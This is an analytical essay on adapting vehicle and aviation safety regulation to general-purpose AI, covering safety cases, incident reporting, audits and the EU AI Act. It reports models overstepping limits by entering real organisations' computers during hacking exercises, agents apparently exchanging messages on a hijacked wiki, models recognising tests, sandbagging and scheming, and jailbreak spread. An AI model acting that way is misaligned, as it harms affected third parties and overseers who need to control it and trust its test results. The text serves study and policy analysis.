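Some users adapt to the model by searching for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Pedestrians don't study a taxi's camera in the same way to find clothes it can't see. Suppose one wording in a million works. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including one that works. Once someone finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can use it within hours, so the failure rate can jump even though the model hasn't changed.

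A general-purpose model's uses also keep changing. Testers can sample last year's requests, but customers will connect the model to new tools, and a mistake that was harmless in a chat window may be serious once the model can make payments. Testers also struggle to keep up with models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models score nearly full marks on a test, the test can't measure further improvement.

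Finally, models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which checks for signs that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same limitation. Volkswagen created a similar problem deliberately when it programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but in either case running more of the same tests doesn't help.

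A measured failure rate therefore cannot prove that a general-purpose model is safe. It can show that the model is safe for the hospital's letters, as long as new letters resemble the tested ones. Tests are also good at revealing danger, because one success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it.

### Can a model stop safely?

A chatbot can refuse a request or end the conversation. An agent is more like a ship, which may not be safe just because its engines have stopped. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, it may leave both the old and the new systems unusable. Stopping also can't unsend an email or undo the leak of a password. Engineers can make the agent save a copy before each change and require a person's approval before any irreversible action.

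Someone also has to notice that the agent should stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A stop button would have helped only if someone had been watching closely enough to press it in time.

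Developers can also withdraw a version and return everyone to an older one. This works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights, because other people can keep running their copies. Fallback states therefore transfer, with these changes, to models that the developer hosts, but mostly not to published ones.

### Auditing the company

Safety management systems transfer best to general-purpose AI because they require only an organisation that makes decisions and keeps records. They are also relevant because some serious failures at AI companies have little to do with neural networks.

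The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged messages. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a model to search the conversations, and staff who read the unexplained ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. An auditor could have looked for this gap without understanding the model, by listing every route to it and asking for proof that the filters ran on each.

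AI companies already have parts of such a system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the companies' safety policies commonly set out when to run evaluations, who oversees them, and how to update the policy. Anthropic also changed its practices after the security incidents, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames partly on a "failure of operational security".

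Outside checks are newer and weaker. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR grants no approval that it could withdraw if a company ignored its findings, and its access depends on its agreement with each company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In a November review, METR had extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. That is a clear improvement, but Anthropic could still remove material, and a vehicle authority would be unlikely to let a carmaker edit its audit.

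An audit of the developer doesn't cover the companies that build products on its model. Carmakers have to pass safety requirements on to their suppliers, but an AI developer is often far larger than its customers and knows much more about the product. Both the developer and the customer would need a safety management system, though a customer such as a hospital could have a much simpler one.

### How would anyone know about an incident?

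People usually notice a car crash, but an AI incident may leave only a few lines in a log. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computers. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

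An AI company with complete logs can search them for a kind of failure it has only just learned about. Few industries can do this. An airline, for example, can't look for a near miss that nobody recorded. Regulators could require AI companies to keep complete logs and to search them whenever a new kind of incident comes to light.

Incident counts mean little without the number of opportunities. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while AISI's nine in 43 runs is about one in five. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to do anything similar, whereas every AISI run combined a hacking task with internet access and no safeguards. ITF advises operators to report the distance and conditions of driving along with crashes. AI companies could similarly report how many tasks their agents did with each kind of access.

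Companies also have reasons to stay quiet. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, but didn't disclose it. After Anthropic reported its first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to ask which models and dates the search covered and whether those three were the only incidents, which they weren't. Incident reporting would work for general-purpose AI if authorities defined an incident, required searches of the logs and made reporting compulsory, as some governments have begun to do.

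### How have researchers adapted safety cases?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues for applying safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It points to the method's use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

Clymer and colleagues, also in 2024, described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. AISI researchers then drafted one template for arguing that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks, and another for arguing that safeguards would contain a model that tried to do harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined whether the cyberattack template's logic held, and then how much confidence its evidence justified.

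The first kind of argument is the simplest because if a model can't do something dangerous, its developers don't have to show that it has good intentions. Google DeepMind used this argument in 2025 to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause such harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understood its own situation. The company's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

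Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praises the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but finds serious gaps.

DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model would need similar skill to do it. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system whose controls failed. They show that one accepted change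 can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, though they don't prove that a scheming model could escape notice.

Barrett and colleagues also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also hadn't specified whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, so the ODD was again missing. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, which would deserve a gentler standard.

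An inability argument also holds only until models gain the missing ability. Developers are trying to make models more capable, and a model that better understands its own situation is more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### What have the risk reports argued?

Anthropic publishes broader documents. In its October 2025 pilot, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible" (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic called the document a risk report because it wasn't claiming to have reached a risk level fixed in advance.

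Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered the whole company, including models used only internally. On sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had no consistent, dangerous goals, that it wasn't deceptive enough to invalidate the tests showing this, and that monitoring and security limited what the model could do. The eight routes to harm that the company examined, such as poisoning the training data of future models, are what a safety engineer would recognise as a list of hazards.

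METR reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments of this model. In March it agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on models automating research, which rated the risk "very low". Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the rating because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

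So both times METR relied partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument, some of which arrived only after release. That evidence is reassuring about Claude Opus 4.6, but relying on it is less reassuring about the method, since a safety case is supposed to justify deployment beforehand. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence against a rare catastrophe.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models act on unintended goals, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect the uncertainty after recent incidents. METR questioned the method in its October review but agreed that the risk was low, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

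The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that catastrophic risks were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new wording, but a company that can change its own threshold has much more freedom than an aircraft maker.

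### Do safety cases give false confidence?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the 2024 proposals from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They mainly complain that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the product is retired, whereas the AI proposals mostly argue that a finished model showed no dangerous behaviour in tests. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested.

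They also object that there is no agreement on which hazards a safety case must cover. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold for severe harm and included incidents with as few as 100 deaths. Without an agreed list, a developer can write a sound argument about the wrong danger. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms what the company wanted to do.

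Anthropic's February report is the best evidence for this worry. The company rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low while its filters were off for tens of thousands of contractors, because it hadn't considered the platforms they used as a source of risk. Even a reviewer who checked the report's arguments carefully might have missed this gap. Anthropic has since raised the rating to low.

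Supporters can point to the same episode, because Anthropic published both the failure and the correction. Barrett and colleagues similarly say they could find the weak steps in DeepMind's argument only because the company had written it down, and they want such publication to become standard. Feakins and colleagues also want to keep safety cases. They sketch one that covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with controls during development, at release and afterwards.

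Supporters of process-based methods would add staged release, which resembles the provisional certificates for autonomous ships. Suppose a developer first admits enough customers for a million uses a day. A week without a failure would put the failure rate below about 4 in 10 million, based on evidence from real users. At a billion uses a day, this still allows about 430 failures daily, but that is well below the limit of 300,000. However, the early customers may be unusually careful, and attackers may wait for the wider release. Companies can also delay the last stage, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Staged public release gives little protection against sabotage inside the company, because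 Anthropic's staff start using a model before its customers do.

The critics are right that today's safety cases can't support a decision to approve a general-purpose model for every use. The method would still work for general-purpose AI with changes. It works best for a stated product and a short list of hazards chosen by someone other than the developer. Reviewers need to see the company's systems as well as its written safety case, and an authority needs the power to refuse approval if the argument fails.

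## Should general-purpose AI be governed sector by sector or under one regime?

A carmaker can now download a model that reasons about traffic, train it further and build it into a car. Vehicle authorities have no power over the company that trained the original model. A regulator for general-purpose AI could have that power, but it would know much less than vehicle authorities do about braking distances and pedestrian crossings. The EU uses both kinds of regulator, and its AI Act of 2024 divides the work between them.

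### What the AI Act leaves to vehicle regulators

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as an obstacle detector or a hiring tool, and for the general-purpose models that companies build into them. The heaviest duties for systems apply to those that count as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), these include safety components of products that EU product law already covers and that an outside body must assess. A driverless car's obstacle detector would qualify.

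The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. How they apply to a product depends on which section of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, a list of product laws, includes the law for that product. Makers of products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the requirements directly. Section B includes cars, trains, marine equipment and part of aviation. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act doesn't apply to these products. Its final articles instead amend the sector laws to make the European Commission take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts new rules for them.

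Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* gives the full wording of the duty for airport security equipment, and the duty is fairly weak. The Commission could consider the requirement for representative training data and still adopt a looser one for cars. The duty also has no deadline. It doesn't apply to the UN forum that wrote Regulation 185, so the Commission may have to add its own EU requirements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, treats machinery more strictly than cars and aircraft. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must ensure that new machinery rules "reflect" the high-risk requirements, and those rules must apply by August 2028. The wording for cars and aircraft is weaker and has no such deadline.

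The amendments also changed when several parts of the Act apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duty to take the high-risk requirements into account in sector rules | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
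| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) cites aviation equipment as an example of products that face the August 2028 date. But for a drone, the main change on that date is the high-risk label, because Article 2(2) exempts it from the detailed duties.

### Aircraft, ships and spacecraft

The aviation entry in Annex I covers only unmanned aircraft and their parts. Article 108 has a wider effect because it amends the EU's main aviation law. EASA is responding through the rulemaking task described earlier, which its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* divides into four parts: a general framework that answers the Act's high-risk requirements, accepted ways to comply with that framework, changes to the rules in each field that Article 108 names, and changes to the rules in other fields, such as aerodromes.

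The 2026 amendments then added similar clauses to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on aerodromes. EASA had already planned to cover aerodromes, but the Commission now has a legal duty to consider the Act's requirements there. The amendments also state that these clauses must not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and certification. A company with a learned landing camera will therefore deal with EASA and won't need a second certificate under the AI Act.

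At sea, the listed law covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry, such as radar, but not the ship as a whole. A network inside an approved radar might fall under it, but the flag State would still decide whether an autonomous ship is safe enough.

Annex I of the EU AI Act contains no space law, so software that steers a satellite isn't high-risk through the product route, however much damage it could do. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for defence and AI developed solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A commercial inspection satellite fits neither exclusion, but hardly any of the Act's detailed duties would apply to its obstacle detector.

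### What must the developer of a general-purpose model do?

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

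The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, so the scheme is closer to American car regulation than to EASA's certification.

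The details come from a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that follow it don't get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a formal EU standard. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

The AI Office also supervises finished systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, except for products covered by Annex I. If Waymo, a sister company of Google, offered driverless rides in Munich, the AI Office would supervise Google's Gemini model and the vehicle authorities would supervise the taxi.

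### Britain and the American states

Britain has gone furthest in relying on existing regulators. In 2023 its government published five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not create an AI regulator or give the principles legal force. The Automated Vehicles Act covers driverless cars, but no British law places comparable duties on the developer of a model inside the car. The AI Security Institute examines leading models but can't block their release. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed the bill.

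Northern Ireland complicates this, because some EU product law still applies there. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts* (2026), the UK government notified the Assembly of only one article in the EU's 2026 amendments, the one on machinery. A maker of AI-controlled machines may therefore have to meet requirements in Belfast that don't apply in Liverpool.

In the United States, several states regulate the developers of the most capable models directly, whatever product the model is used in. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up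 to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three states approves models in advance. All three have adopted incident reporting, and Illinois has also adopted outside audits. These are two of the vehicle regulators' methods that suit general-purpose AI best.

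### A driving model with three developers behind it

Alpamayo 1.5 is a driving model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in March 2026. It takes in camera images and produces a written line of reasoning and a path for the car to follow. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* describes it as ready for commercial use and built on another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2. The 8-billion-weight version of Cosmos-Reason2 is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*.

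NVIDIA's driving software is already in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. TechSpot reported that the Alpamayo platform would debut in that car, but the platform also includes simulation tools and data, so the CLA may not use an Alpamayo model to steer. Suppose another carmaker puts Alpamayo 1.5 into a driverless taxi and applies for approval under Regulation 185.

The carmaker has to prove that the whole taxi is safe, including the model. Only the carmaker, not NVIDIA or Alibaba, has a duty to pass safety requirements on to suppliers. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) makes users responsible for complying with the law.

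Alibaba's duties depend partly on how much computing it used. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token, a word or part of a word in the training data. Alibaba has reported training its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the language part alone took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can produce language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Qwen3-VL-8B is well above that threshold, but below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk and far below the 10²⁶ operations above which California's law applies.

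Alibaba therefore probably has to meet the EU's basic duties. But the Act doesn't require providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk to document them or inform the companies that build on them. Since Qwen3-VL-8B has an open licence, Alibaba needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

| Company | Part in the product | Probable duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
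| Alibaba | Trained the general-purpose model | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
| NVIDIA | Adapted it for driving | Mostly whatever its contract with the carmaker requires |
| Carmaker | Builds it into the taxi | Safety case, audits and monitoring for the whole vehicle |

NVIDIA could also have the same duties as Alibaba if it changed the model enough. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original model, and adapting it for driving would probably take less.

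### What does the carmaker not know?

The carmaker may not know which pictures Alibaba used to train its model. If they included the public driving scenes that the carmaker later uses as a test, the score will be too high. A broad summary of the training content won't show whether those scenes were included or how often wheelchair users appear.

Published scores don't fill the gap. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, reports that its underlying model answered 66.2 per cent of questions correctly in a test of understanding driving scenes, compared with 62.2 per cent for a similar-sized Qwen model. This suggests NVIDIA's extra training helped, but a safety case needs to show how often the car fails to stop for someone.

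The model's design makes some evidence harder to interpret. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that an earlier release begins with a plain-English instruction: "You are a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions." Nobody could trace a braking distance to that sentence. One part of the model then generates the written reasoning, and another generates the path. After a crash, the written reasoning would help investigators only if it matched what the car did.

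The open licence partly makes up for this. The carmaker can run millions of its own tests on the weights, freeze the version it tested and keep using that version even if NVIDIA withdraws it. It couldn't do all of this with a model it could reach only over the internet.

The maker of a hospital scanner built on Alibaba's model would have a legal claim to information that the maker of a driverless taxi lacks. From August 2028, Article 25 will require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the maker needs. This applies to general-purpose models even if they have an open licence, and the European Union has added fines for suppliers that don't comply. Article 2(2) exempts cars from Article 25, and Article 25 isn't among the requirements that the Commission must take into account for them. Scanner makers may still find Article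 25 hard to enforce against a company whose model anyone can download.

Waymo can get information more easily because it and Google have the same parent company. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model trained using Gemini that interprets unusual scenes, alongside a faster component that combines camera, lidar and radar data. According to Waymo (2026), the Gemini-trained model gives the driving software "hints", for example about a police officer's hand signals.

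Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, producing convincing but false output. He was criticising rivals that rely on a single end-to-end model, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the danger is real. Waymo's separate components give an assessor more to check.

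General-purpose models can also affect the evidence an assessor uses. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo builds simulated worlds with Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind. If the simulator and the driving model learned the same inaccurate representation of floodwater, the car could pass every simulated flood test and still drive into a real flood. An assessor would need to know how much training data the two models share, and that information belongs to their developers.

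### What does fragmentation cost?

Companies have to prove or report the same thing more than once. A developer could have to report one incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, on different forms and perhaps under different definitions. In the EU, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where a Section A product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that makers can skip the duplicate requirement. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. White & Case advises businesses that the later deadlines don't materially reduce the work.

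Fragmentation also leaves gaps. For example, the carmaker has no right to information, and there are almost no rules for satellite software. Some gaps are older than AI. ITF points out that neither vehicle rules nor driver licensing suits a vehicle that operates itself.

Companies can also go where the rules are weakest. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A California permit might not have prevented this, since the car had a safety driver who was looking away. But Uber had avoided California's requirement by crossing a state border, and a company that offers a model over the internet doesn't have a physical product to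 move.

### What is fragmentation good for?

Sector regulators can ask more precise questions than a general AI regulator can. EASA suggests that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may not need qualification if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but does need it if the company relies on unchecked output for a safety-related task. An engineer might use a language model to summarise maintenance records and then compare every line with the originals. An aviation inspector can judge whether that check is realistic during a night shift, while an official who regulates language models in general probably can't.

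Another benefit is that states can try different rules. New York and Illinois followed California's basic approach, and Illinois added independent audits. If the audits uncover problems that published frameworks don't, the other states will have a reason to require audits too. There are no results yet, and regulators will learn little unless somebody compares the states.

Separate regulators can also limit the damage from each other's mistakes. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash. The FAA, which had certified the MAX, still considered it safe and grounded it only on 13 March, after Europe and many other countries had acted. If a single regulator had covered the whole world, all those aircraft might have kept flying until that regulator reversed its position.

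Under the AI Act, one delay affected many industries. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that makers of high-risk systems were meant to use. By October 2026 they had published only one, according to the European Parliament. The delay helped push back the high-risk rules for products ranging from hiring software to medical devices. Meanwhile, the UN adopted its rules for driverless cars and EASA issued its first proposal. Sector regulators can be slow too, but the late aviation standard affects only aviation.

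### Could an international body certify whole countries?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to limit forum shopping between countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, check whether each country's government enforces them, and certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Other countries would then refuse goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made using it. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

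The proposal borrows from the aviation body ICAO, IMO, and the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering. Aviation provides the best evidence that this can work. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, and the FAA restricts airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained the top rating in September 2023. IMO also audits its members but can't take away their right to register ships, which helps explain why lenient flag States survive.

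The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI. An airline's planes have to land, and an airport can turn them away. But the taxi in the example could be a German car with American software developed from a Chinese model. If one of those countries lost its certificate, customs officers could not tell from inspecting the car that it was affected, so they would have to rely on the carmaker's records.

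Another problem is that governments don't yet agree on what a sufficient safety case for a general-purpose model would contain, whereas ICAO's standards were decades old before it began its audits. A country's certificate is also weak evidence that any particular product is safe. For example, the United States had one of the world's most respected aviation authorities when it approved the flawed 737 MAX.

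Politics may be the biggest obstacle. The scheme would need the United States and China, and losing its certificate would probably hurt either country less than losing such a large member would hurt the organisation. Poorer countries could fail because they lack inspectors, even if they have no dangerous AI industry, and then lose access to trade and chips. The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Supporters might reasonably reply that aviation rules started out incomplete too, and that market access gives governments a reason to improve.

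No government has created the organisation. The closest attempt to sort countries by their access to AI was a US rule of January 2025 that set different limits on advanced chips for different groups of countries. It grouped them by security concerns rather than by how well they supervised AI, and the next administration withdrew it that May. The EU applies its AI Act directly to foreign companies that sell there. More modestly, EASA recommends that aviation authorities develop common questions and terminology without all copying one regulatory model. This wouldn't stop a determined company from choosing a lenient country, but it would make evidence from different countries easier to compare.

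### Sectoral, general or layered?

The best argument for leaving general-purpose AI to sector regulators is that harm depends on use. If a model misidentifies a bicycle in a photo album, the error is a nuisance, but the same error in a taxi could kill someone. Only the vehicle authority can judge whether the taxi's lidar, speed and brakes make the error harmless. It can also keep the taxi off the road without stopping a hospital from using the same model safely. The EU's decision to move machinery to Section B suggests that lawmakers were at least partly persuaded by this argument.

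But some dangers don't belong to any sector. A model can help someone make a biological weapon without being part of a car or a medical device, and a model used only inside its developer's company may never come before a product regulator. A general regulator could also examine a model used in several sectors once, instead of ten authorities each hiring scarce AI experts to repeat the work.

It could also recognise patterns that separate regulators would miss. Suppose a flaw in a shared model causes one incident a year on average in each of five sectors, and a regulator investigates after three incidents. If incidents occur independently and a regulator expects m of them a year, its chance of seeing at least three is

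P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

A regulator covering one sector would expect one incident (m = 1) and have an 8 per cent chance of seeing at least three (P). The chance that at least one of the five sector regulators would see three or more is 34 per cent. A general regulator that received all the reports would expect five incidents and have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least three. However, its staff would have to pick them out from a larger number of unrelated reports and recognise that, for example, a misread road sign and a misread X-ray had the same cause.

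A layered system could keep most of both advantages. A general regulator would examine the model and its developer, while the sector regulator would decide whether a particular product is safe enough. This seems the best of the three options, and the EU already has much of the structure. It mainly lacks a connection between the layers when the product is a car, an aircraft or a ship. The EU could extend Article 25's right to information to manufacturers of these products, and require developers to warn these manufacturers about newly discovered faults.

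The risk is that each regulator assumes the other has checked. The AI Office might approve of a developer's testing without considering driving, and a vehicle authority might take its approval as evidence that the model can drive. The law would have to specify that a favourable review of a model never counts as proof that a product is safe.

A warning system would also need a record of where each model is used. Without one, Alibaba can't warn a carmaker that got its model through two layers of other companies. Carmakers already track which vehicles contain a faulty airbag, so authorities could require them to record the base AI model and version in each vehicle in the same way. The AI Office could then tell vehicle authorities which approved cars contain a model with a newly discovered fault, even if the model's original developer didn't know about those cars.
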